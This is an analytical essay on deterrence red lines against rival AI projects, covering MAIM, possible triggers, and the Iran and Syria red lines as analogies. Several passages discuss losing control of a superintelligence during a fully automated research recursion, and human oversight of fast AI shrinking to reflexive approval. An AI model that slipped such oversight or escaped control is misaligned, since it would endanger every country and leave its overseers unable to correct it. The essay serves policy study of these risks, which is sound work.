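# Red lines for deterring rival AI projects

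## What a red line for AI projects has to do

In international politics, a red line is a limit, stated or understood, that one state will not let another cross without a response. Governments have drawn red lines around invasions, nuclear programs and chemical weapons. Since 2025, some strategists have considered drawing them around artificial intelligence. A state would warn its rivals that certain AI projects endanger it, and that it would sabotage or even attack those projects if they went ahead. The threat can deter rivals only if they can tell which projects would trigger a response, so much of the debate is about where states could draw the line and how anyone would know that a rival had crossed it.

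### Deterrence

Deterrence theory began in criminology, with Jeremy Bentham's supposition that criminals weigh the punishment against the gain, and Cold War strategists turned it into a doctrine for nuclear weapons. The war historian Lawrence Freedman's *Introduction* (2021) to a collection on deterrence defines it as convincing another party that it will lose more than it can gain by taking a particular step.

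*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, breaks deterrence into parts. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to work on the most advanced AI. In his account, a deterrer wants to keep another party from taking some action. It communicates a red line and attaches a threat, which is a commitment to penalize the other party for crossing the line. In his example, the United States wants to deter China from a large-scale military attack on Taiwan. The red line, which the United States leaves implicit, is the start of such an attack, and the threat includes American military intervention and severe economic consequences.

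The cost can take two forms, which Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation calls denial and punishment in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018). Denial means making the action unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops to defeat an invasion. Punishment means imposing penalties beyond the immediate contest, such as sanctions or nuclear escalation. According to most of the classic studies Mazarr reviews, denial is more reliable, because an aggressor may doubt that the defender will carry out a punishment that endangers them both. A threat to disable an AI project is primarily a threat of denial.

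Deterrence also involves a promise. The think tank Defense Priorities (2025) lists an implicit assurance that an adversary who refrains will not suffer, alongside the capability and the will to act. Mazarr draws a similar point from the economist Thomas Schelling, that the pain has to appear to depend on the adversary's behavior. So a red line has to make clear which AI projects are safe from attack as well as which are forbidden, because a state that expects sabotage whatever kind of AI it builds gains nothing by holding back.

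### Why states might threaten a rival's AI project

Two fears about superintelligence could drive a state to make such a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first fear is that a rival that built one and kept control of it might gain such an advantage in weapons that it could dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects specific worries, including that such an AI could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating the adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defense that lets nothing through. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would thwart such schemes even against a superintelligence,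 but it adds that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make states quick to attack in a crisis. The second fear is that the rival loses control of its superintelligence, which would endanger every country, including the rival's own. A project that rivals see as a threat to their survival, in either way, is a destabilizing AI project.

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that these fears would produce a standoff, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In this standoff, states watch one another's AI projects. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance, the others disable its project before it succeeds, starting with covert sabotage and using open force only as a last resort. Because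 every government can foresee this, none has much reason to make the bid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider this sort of deterrence promising because it slows all sides at once instead of speeding them up as a race does. But they also warn that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

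The nuclear comparison is loose, and the difference matters for red lines. Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation for an attack, and nobody needs a definition to recognize a nuclear strike. A state acting on MAIM would take preventive action, against a threat it expects later, rather than preemptive action, against an attack about to begin. It would have to judge from outside how far an unfinished project had come.

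In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the proposal was a forecast of what states will do or advice on what they should do. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in their later defense, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, offer both. They expect states to turn to sabotage anyway once a rival nears superintelligence, and recommend graduated responses, inspections and talks about red lines to make that impulse less erratic. Their forecast implies that red lines will exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and they advise writing them down, or at least discussing them, to make war by misunderstanding less likely.

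### The seven conditions

Drawing on Mazarr and other work on deterrence, Abecassis made a checklist of what successful deterrence requires:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
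5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs whatever the rival might gain on balance.
7. The rival is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

Abecassis doubted that MAIM would meet the conditions that concern the threat. He expected sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, and a delay matters little to a government that believes superintelligence would bring it permanent security and that someone else might get there first. A strong enough threat would then have to target things other than AI projects, which is punishment and carries a greater risk of escalation. He allowed that cautious leaders might avoid an investment they stood a good chance of losing. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat is useful even against a rival that continues, because the rival has to spend heavily on protecting its project and because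 its refusal to negotiate would amply confirm its intentions to other states.

That dispute over strength and resolve matters only once the three conditions for red lines hold, because even a state with overwhelming force cannot deter an action it cannot detect or define.

### What the line itself has to do

The red line against invading Taiwan is close to ideal. China cannot invade without attacking, so the line and the unwanted action coincide. A force large enough to take the island would have to gather ships and troops where satellites can see them. Beijing and Washington both understand what an attack is, although Washington keeps its response strategically ambiguous. The line is weaker against actions short of an attack. Abecassis notes that Taiwan, like Ukraine, is a familiar setting for salami tactics, in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify a response.

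No AI project has a moment like the start of a landing. If a government draws its line at fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call the most plausible path to AI dominance, other paths stay open. Abecassis says that acceptable uses of AI, such as autonomous software development, are close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. If they are that close, a rival might gain the advantage the line is meant to prevent without crossing it. The line would then fail the first condition, even if it were perfectly clear and every data center had inspectors.

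Monitoring is a separate difficulty. AI can't easily be counted the way planes and missiles can, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and current assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Even developers with full access could not predict how good their next model would be at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Abecassis. A model they build for programming is likely to get better at AI research too, whether or not they intend it. Its abilities also keep growing after its main training, as engineers refine it and give it tools. A foreign intelligence service has to follow all of this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold made this his central objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress and that its proponents underrate how hard this is.

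Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis called this circular. A state needs a line it can monitor before it can make the threat, but it needs inspections to monitor the line, and only a successful threat would bring inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start from what states can do alone, above all espionage, and mature into a system of verification. That breaks the circle if spies can see well enough at the beginning. It leaves open how well they would have to see, which depends a great deal on what they are looking for. A building full of chips is easier to spot than a change in how a laboratory uses its models.

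The third condition, clear communication, has the longest record of failure outside AI. Mazarr gives Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990 as cases in which the United States declined to be clear about what it would resist, and highly motivated aggressors persuaded themselves that they could present it with a fait accompli. Freedman writes that deterrence works best with unambiguous lines that states have established over time and linked to vital interests. No line around AI has had decades to become established, and the term politicians use most readily is ambiguous. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. Rendall and colleagues mention writers who hold that AGI has already arrived, but also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose estimates gave even odds of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks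 by 2047. If a government threatened to act against "AGI", its rival would already have crossed the line on one reading and be decades away from it on another. Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who believe that deterrence can tolerate a good deal of vagueness, call AGI too vacuous to use as a red line.

Superintelligence is a slightly better term for what states fear, but it would make a poor tripwire. The definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* covers nearly all cognitive tasks, while IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines it as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. An AI could meet one definition well before the other. Under either definition, a state that waited to confirm that a rival had superintelligence would act too late.

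### Five kinds of trigger

A red line therefore needs a trigger, an observable fact that would set off the response before a project reaches superintelligence. Possible triggers differ in what an observer has to find out.

An *input* trigger concerns the materials of AI development. Developers create a model in a training run, during which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model to fit a vast body of data. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. "Compute" is the general name for this processing power. Abecassis proposed input triggers based on the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Chip plants and large data centers take years to build and are hard to hide. However, compute is only a proxy for the danger. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid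 Extinction*, another MIRI publication, note that if a little further training on an existing model were enough to produce a dangerous ability, other nations might get no early warning.

A *capability* trigger depends on what the AI can do. Barnett and Scher give the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. This kind of line is closer to the harm that states fear, and it would treat two projects of very different sizes the same if their models were equally dangerous. But someone has to test the model to know whether it has crossed the line, and a rival government usually has no access to it.

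An *activity* trigger depends on what the people and machines in a project are doing. The leading example is the intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation without human researchers. A project can have a model capable of this work and never use it for that, so the observer has to learn what is happening inside the laboratory as well as how capable the model is.

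An *intent* trigger depends on a project's purpose. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). A foreign government could learn that purpose from the recommendation before anyone bought chips for the project. But a purpose is easy to conceal or rename, and two governments could run identical data centers for different purposes.

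A *relative lead* trigger depends on how far one side is ahead of the other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, which implies that at some point a rival's advantage becomes intolerable, whatever the rival is doing. Of the triggers, this one most closely matches the fear of domination. But it is also the only one that a state could cross without changing its behavior, because its competitor had a setback. The leading state would then find it hard to know what it had to refrain from.

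### Early lines and late lines

A project would usually set off these triggers in a rough order. It gathers chips, carries out a training run, has a model whose abilities testers can measure, and then perhaps uses that model for further AI research. At some stage it may also gain a lead. Its intent can become public before any of this or stay secret throughout. Choosing a trigger therefore also means choosing how early to draw the line.

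Barnett and Scher argue against late lines in terms of breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Other nations have to detect the move and respond within that time, so a line can work only if detecting a crossing, deciding what to do and acting together take less time than getting from the line to the outcome they fear. Suppose detection takes two months and a response takes one. A line three weeks short of superintelligence is then useless, while a line a year short of it leaves nine months to spare, in which the two governments could also talk.

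Much of the disagreement over using automated research as a trigger is about B. Abecassis thought an intelligence recursion could plausibly run too fast for anyone to identify and respond to it, and he described a reaction at that stage as the latest one possible. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they regard as plenty of time. On the figures above, a gap of only months would leave little margin, and a false alarm or a divided cabinet could use it up.

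Moving the line earlier lengthens B and usually shortens D, since chips and data centers are easier to see than research practices. But it also forbids more work that would have harmed no one. Abecassis openly accepts this drawback: his alternative would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay its other benefits. MIRI, which wants a halt on other grounds, can accept that delay more easily than a government that counts on AI for economic growth. The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* was more attractive in this respect, since states could keep developing AI for acceptable uses and would have to avoid only destabilizing projects. Abecassis objects that the two are hard to separate because the same general advance in models serves both.

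Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines are an effective way to govern autonomous AI research. One worried that lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. Another said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that prompted the concern. For example, anyone with access to the records can check compliance with a ceiling on FLOP, but the ceiling is a very poor indicator of whether a given model is dangerous.

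Another problem with an early red line is that both rivals may already have crossed it. They would then have to switch off machines they own or give up models they already use. In Mazarr's terms, this would be compellence, which aims to force an action, rather than deterrence, which aims to prevent one.

Governments could ease the trade-off with inspections or longer breakout times. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspections, once in place, would let states commit themselves to earlier lines with wider safety margins and enforce finer distinctions between permitted and forbidden work. Barnett and Scher add that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip plants, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They warn that once AIs can automate AI research, breakout could be very quick even with little compute, and countries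 might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Verifying that a rival had deleted its copies looks difficult.

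## Iran's enriched uranium and Syria's chemical weapons

In 2012, two leaders publicly drew red lines around weapons programs they could only partly observe. On August 20, President Barack Obama warned Syria about its chemical weapons. On September 27, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it to show how far Israel would let Iran go in enriching uranium. Netanyahu's line was almost numerical, while Obama's was an offhand phrase, but both ran into a problem that Cold War strategists had described long before.

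### Salami tactics and faits accomplis

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling credits children with inventing salami tactics. A parent tells a child not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, which isn't quite going in. When the parent allows this, he stands up, wades about, and then goes a little deeper. Soon the parent is only asking him to stay in view.

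Adults can do the same because most commitments are vague in their details, often unavoidably. Schelling writes that no state goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across its border. So every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. A challenger can look for it with small trespasses, calling them accidents if they meet resistance and enlarging them if they don't. This is easiest when no sharp step separates a minor offense from a serious one, as with uranium enrichment and the gradual automation of AI research.

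The tactic can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time before the 1962 missile crisis, without realizing how little more the United States would tolerate. He suggested that a state that can't define its commitments exactly might gain from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", because its rivals would then be less sure they could safely exploit a loophole. Governments worried about a war by misunderstanding would find this advice uncomfortable.

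*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes each slice as a fait accompli. A state changes the situation without its adversary's consent, and the adversary has to accept the change or try to reverse it. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman illustrates the idea with an armed robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber could shoot him, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over, which works only if the threat is credible. He could also grab the wallet, which requires no credible threat, and bet that the man won't fight to get it back.

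States seize territory this way more often than they obtain it by threats. Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* cites Altman's count of 65 limited land grabs since 1945, including Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an unclear border or an island between two countries. That figure doesn't account for the gray areas that nobody seized. But in case studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, which draw on declassified documents, he also found that governments looked for gaps in each other's red lines and took what they could without opening fire.

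Altman argues that a red line is vulnerable if it is imprecise, impossible to verify, incomplete (so that the rival can reach the same goal another way) or arbitrary. Abecassis's conditions for a red line already cover the first three weaknesses, but not arbitrariness. A line at a natural break, such as a coastline or the difference between none and some, is harder to erode in small steps than one partway along a scale, where the next step looks much like the last.

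### Why Netanyahu drew his line at uranium

Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, compared the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse. He said that enriching the uranium took many years and thousands of centrifuges in large industrial plants, which Israel could see and could still attack. Iran could make the detonator in less than a year, perhaps in a few months, in a workshop the size of a classroom that Israel might never find. Netanyahu praised his intelligence agencies but didn't trust them to catch these last steps, because for more than two years they had missed an enrichment plant that Iran was building under a mountain.

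Netanyahu therefore drew his line at uranium enrichment, a measurable proxy for the Iranian bomb he feared. A line at Iran's decision to build a bomb would have depended on intent, and nobody outside the Iranian leadership could have said when Iran crossed it. But progress in enrichment appeared in the public reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plants. Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that his figures came from those reports and that anyone could read them online.

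Netanyahu divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages and put the red line before the end of the medium stage, because most of the work of enrichment is done by then. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and enrichment removes the others. Taking away 115 of them leaves one in 25, or 4%, which suits a power station. Taking away another 20 leaves one in five, or 20%, which is the medium level. After just four more are removed, the uranium is nearly pure uranium-235. Netanyahu estimated that once Iran had enough 20% uranium, it would be a few months, possibly a few weeks, from having the material for its first bomb.

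Netanyahu gave no quantity in kilograms. Analysts inferred a limit of about 240 to 250 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Enriched further, that amount could yield enough material for one bomb. People could misread him even with a diagram. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for 'Clear Red Line' on Iran* put the line at nearly enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, a stage later than he had.

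Obama's line for Iran was later still, at an actual weapon. Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement to Netanyahu's assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is essentially the same as having a bomb. If Iran would still have needed a long time to build a working weapon, Netanyahu's line risked a war over a danger that was further off than it looked. Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) also criticized the reliance on tangible indicators to set limits for Iran. But Netanyahu argued, in effect, that a later line would be useless if nobody could see Iran reach it.

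The two allies were thus threatening Iran over different things. In *"Red Lines" On Iran*, Shashank Joshi complained in 2013 that having so many red lines blurred Western policy, especially American policy.

### How Iran stayed below the line

In August 2012 the IAEA reported that Iran had produced 189 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20% and still held 91. Netanyahu predicted that at the current rate Iran would finish the medium stage of enrichment by the following summer at the latest. By November 2013 Iran had produced 410 kilograms of the gas, far more than the implied limit, but it held only 196. It had converted more than half into uranium oxide, which it said would fuel a research reactor in Tehran.

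Iran had crossed the 250-kilogram line by February 2013 if one counts all the enriched uranium it had produced, which the IAEA put at 280 kilograms. Its stock of enriched uranium gas never passed 250 kilograms, because Iran converted some of the gas to oxide. Chemists can turn the oxide back into gas, but that takes time and inspectors would probably have noticed, so the conversion did put Iran further from a bomb.

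This is some evidence that the line worked. But the reactor did need fuel, sanctions were hurting Iran's economy, and in June 2013 Iranians elected a president who favored negotiation. Any of these could have held the stock down.

Between the two reports, Iran went from about 11,000 installed centrifuges to about 19,000. Not all of them were running, but they gave Iran the means to turn a given stock into bomb material faster, and Netanyahu's limit didn't cover them. The Washington Institute, a think tank, argued for several red lines because Iran might rush for a bomb at its declared plants or work entirely in secret, and one line couldn't block every route.

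A ceiling on the size of AI training runs could have the same gap. If researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, a developer can stay under the ceiling and still get closer to the capabilities its rivals fear.

### How Iran passed it

Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% under an interim agreement of November 2013, and the nuclear deal of 2015 limited it to 3.67%. The United States left the deal in 2018. The following year, Brewer and Nephew's *The new red line on Iran will fail* described a new American limit, under which Washington would not let the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb fall below one year.

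This was a measure of breakout time, which tracks the danger much more closely than a number of kilograms does, but outsiders had to estimate it. It also didn't hold. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, well beyond Netanyahu's medium stage. By December, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021), its breakout time was probably as little as a month. American officials had become less exact by then. President Joe Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon on his watch, and his envoy Robert Malley said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort".

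The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran had 43 kilograms in May 2022 and about 441 in mid-June 2025, enough for roughly ten bombs. Israel and the United States first openly attacked Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, more than four years after Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. A year later, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2026) said in *Russia Has Red Lines & Nuclear Weapons* that American and Iranian forces were trading attacks again.

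As the uranium limits gave way, attention moved to the work of building the weapon itself, which Netanyahu had considered too easy to hide. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), by the American advocacy group JINSA, recounts that US and Israeli officials disclosed in June 2024 that Iran was modeling nuclear weapons on computers. It adds that Washington had reportedly sent Iran a private warning. Brewer and Miller had estimated that Iran would need another year or two to make a weapon that a missile could carry. That is longer than the month it needed for the uranium, but inspectors don't track this work, so other governments would have more trouble detecting and stopping it.

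### "A whole bunch" of chemical weapons

Obama set his red line on Syria a month after a Syrian spokesman had seemed to confirm for the first time that the country had chemical weapons, as the Arms Control Association noted. A reporter asked Obama whether he might use the military, if only to keep the weapons safe. Obama answered that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his "calculus", according to the White House transcript. A moment later he warned of "enormous consequences" if the United States saw movement or use of the weapons, but this time he didn't mention an amount.

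The answer therefore contained two possible red lines. A single shell of nerve gas would have crossed the stricter one. Under the looser one, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could suppose that some amount was allowed. Schelling had used poison gas as an example of this difficulty. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he observes that "no gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances.

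Reports of small attacks followed, including one at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, in March 2013 and another at Saraqib in April. The government and the rebels blamed each other for Khan al-Assal. World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* recounts that the emerging evidence of sarin, a nerve agent, turned attention back to Obama's words. That April he said that the world could not permit the "systematic use" of such weapons on civilians, which seemed to raise the threshold again. In June the White House concluded that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times and had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the opposition more military support.

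On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs of Damascus. The US government counted more than 1,400 dead, while Britain estimated at least 350. The escalation from smaller attacks to this one fits Schelling's account of a challenger who enlarges small trespasses when they meet little resistance. Nobody outside Damascus can show that Assad planned the escalation, but by August he had good reason to think that small attacks would not bring an American strike.

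A red line against "substantially automated" AI research would invite the same kind of testing.

### Failure or disarmament

Obama (2013), in *On The Use of Chemical Weapons by Syrian Government*, called Ghouta the worst chemical attack of the century. He said he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. Before Congress decided, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Assad's government joined the treaty that bans such weapons and declared about 1,300 metric tons of them. By June 2014, international inspectors had overseen the removal of the last declared stocks from Syria.

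Critics say the red line failed because Assad crossed it and the promised consequences never came, so other adversaries could conclude that American threats were hollow. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, reserve judgment on whether the policy was wise but call its execution "bungled" and argue that it needlessly harmed relations with France, which had been ready to join a strike. Obama's defenders reply that the threat removed more chemical weapons than bombing could have. Bombing would have left much of the stockpile in place and might have spread some of it.

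Both sides have a case because they're judging different things. The line failed as a deterrent, since it was meant to stop Assad from using the weapons and he used them. The threat of a strike after Ghouta was compellence, and it worked. Assad had most to fear in the weeks just after the attack, so Washington could offer not to strike in return for a concession he had refused before.

The disarmament was incomplete, however. Syrian forces used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, so they had either kept some or made more. They also turned to chlorine, which Syria had been allowed to keep because it is widely used in industry, though using it as a weapon remained illegal. *Syria* (Tertrais, 2018) describes several more alleged chlorine attacks, including in Eastern Ghouta. Industrial chemicals were hard to separate from weapons, and Abecassis expects the same trouble in separating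 acceptable AI projects from destabilizing ones.

### Clear lines and vague consequences

In *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais warns against being vague about both where a red line is and what will happen if a rival crosses it. Obama's red line was vague in both ways, since nobody could tell how much "a whole bunch" was or what he would do if his calculus changed. Netanyahu was much clearer about the limit and left the response open. Data that Morgan, Bapat and Krustev collected on threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000 suggest that it is better to be vague about the response than about the limit, since threats with specific demands succeeded more often.

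Tertrais also recognizes a drawback of precision: a rival can take a precise limit as permission for everything beneath it. Iran's 196 kilograms of gas were uncomfortably close to the implied limit but still within it. A government designing an AI red line therefore has reason to set the limit well short of the danger and to expect rivals to go right up to it.

Governments also change their red lines, and rivals notice. Nigel Gould-Davies, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, uses the Syrian case to argue that red lines are almost never fixed, because what states say they won't accept can change quickly. In September 2013, Obama said that the world, not he, had set the line. Some changes are reasonable, because Washington learned more about Iran between 2012 and 2021 and Iran's nuclear program changed. But each retreat gives the rival reason to hope for another. If a government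 defined a red line for AI by abilities that soon became ordinary, it would have to move that line more often than these were moved.

Altman cautions that a clear declaratory policy, in which a government says in advance when and how it would respond, is "no panacea". He prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin, whom the Soviet Union could not push aside without starting a fight. Inspectors living at a data center might be a weak equivalent, since expelling them would be a public act. But Iran showed that a state can also reduce inspection in small steps. It restricted the IAEA's access in February 2021 and removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022.

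## Fully automated AI research as the trigger in Superintelligence Strategy

The best-known red line for AI is the intelligence recursion, in which AIs take over all the research that produces new AIs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that superintelligence would probably emerge from such a recursion. Netanyahu could draw his red line at an amount of uranium because inspectors measured Iran's stock and published the figures, but a recursion has no physical stock to measure. A state that wanted to stop a rival from starting one would have to know whether people or AIs were doing the research inside the rival's laboratories.

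### What counts as a recursion

AI companies already use AI heavily in their research, but people still direct the work. An engineer might have a model write code and run an experiment, but the engineer decides whether to build the result into the next system. In a recursion, AIs would make those decisions too, and the AIs they designed would go on to design the next generation. The term "recursion" refines an older one, "recursive self-improvement", which suggests a single AI rewriting itself, while Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind a large population of AIs working together.

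Superintelligence Strategy illustrates fully automated AI research with a company that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human, and then makes 10,000 copies. Together, the copies would be equivalent to a million researchers who never sleep. Yet the paper then considers "only a tenfold speedup overall", which would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

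A fleet of that size is now plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that one leading company could run 2 million to 200 million AIs as researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests AIs used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million, and the range allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AIs need no more computing power to run than current ones. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

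### From a million researchers to a tenfold speedup

Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain why so many researchers would bring such a modest gain, though the word "only" suggests they meant it as a cautious figure. Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that could account for it. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and a larger workforce duplicates more of its own efforts. AI research also needs data and chips for experiments, and adding researchers doesn't increase the number of chips. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Other steps are slow no matter who does them, such as training a leading model, which can take three months or more.

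Slow steps alone could cap the speedup. If a tenth of a project's time goes on steps that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast AIs could make the whole project at most ten times faster. Nobody knows the real fraction. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow a recursion, and mixed evidence on how much chips would. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosive acceleration if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do.

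### Monopoly and loss of control

Superintelligence Strategy links fully automated AI research to both of the fears that could drive states to threaten a rival's project. If the research advanced fast enough to produce superintelligence, it could give one country a "strategic monopoly", the paper's term for complete dominance over its rivals. Slower progress might still put a country so far ahead that others could not catch up for years.

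Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any country would get far enough ahead. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, progress was coming at a digestible pace, and China could probably steal a leading American model. A reply posted beneath their article argues that a recursion could turn a small gap in time into a large gap in capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) likewise expects self-improving AI to widen the distance between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If a recursion sped up progress tenfold, a country that started six months early would make five years of ordinary progress before its rival began. The rival could narrow the gap by stealing a model, but it would have to keep stealing, because a model copied in January would be five years of ordinary progress behind by July.

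The other fear is loss of control, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would very probably happen if people started a full-speed recursion with the best existing safeguards. Those safeguards are only moderately reliable on current models, and they would have to improve as fast as the AIs did. Nobody could rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking loss of control. People could inspect the AIs' code and decisions at each step, but that would slow the process to human speed, and a government afraid of losing a race would be tempted to skip the inspections. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of disaster above 10%.

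The two dangers don't always call for the same red line. If the United States and China ran equally fast recursions, neither would gain a monopoly, but both could lose control. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even a country's allies would have reason to worry about its recursion, since a loss of control would harm them too. But a slow recursion that several governments jointly supervised might avoid both dangers, and *Superintelligence Strategy* looks forward to one during a future period of détente. A government that threatened to sabotage any recursion would therefore forbid that one too. If it threatened only reckless recursions, it would have to say how slow and how closely supervised a recursion must be to be allowed.

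### A fleet of thousands

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out an escalation ladder of responses to a rival's AI project, from espionage up to open attacks and beyond, but it does not specify which advances in AI would move a state from one rung to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues count defining such thresholds among their "wicked problems", which have no final solution. They write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. A laboratory could not use this prediction as a rule, because it depends on what rivals fear.

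Superintelligence Strategy describes the trigger in two ways. In the main text, it is a project carrying out a recursion, in which AI designs its successors. An appendix instead lists the capability for fully autonomous AI research, along with advanced hacking and expert virology, as a critical ability that should guide policy. These triggers differ because a company might have a model with that capability and never use it to design a successor.

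After the paper was published, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line, in a post on X that Abecassis quotes. This example is the closest thing to a definition of the red line. He added that a recursion would probably take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it.

"Thousands" excludes a small experiment, but a foreign observer wouldn't learn much from the number of agents (AIs that carry out tasks on their own), because companies run fleets of this size for ordinary purposes. In 2026, as Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on a single set of cybersecurity tests. Whether a project meets the trigger therefore depends mostly on whether its research is "fully" automated.

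A laboratory could keep its AI research from counting as "fully" automated by leaving a person in charge of approvals. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a similar red line: no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. That proposal leaves open what makes approval meaningful, a question Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up. A manager who signs off on a training plan that no human could follow has still explicitly approved it. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same problem in a military setting, where they worry that human oversight of fast AI systems could shrink to reflexively clicking "accept".

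### Too gradual and too late

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, beginning with a clear red line. A country may tolerate a rival's nuclear weapons for decades, but it knows what to do when they are launched at it. They see no equivalent moment in AI, and ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually toward superintelligence. In a footnote, they acknowledge that for countries without a recognized right to nuclear weapons, the red line is building a bomb, which they also call clear and visible. Iran's years of enrichment just short of a bomb make that line look less clear.

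They also doubted that leaders would act on a red line even if they had one. Governments see training AI models as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. To reverse that view, a leader would need to be very confident both that superintelligence would bring domination and that the rival was close to achieving it.

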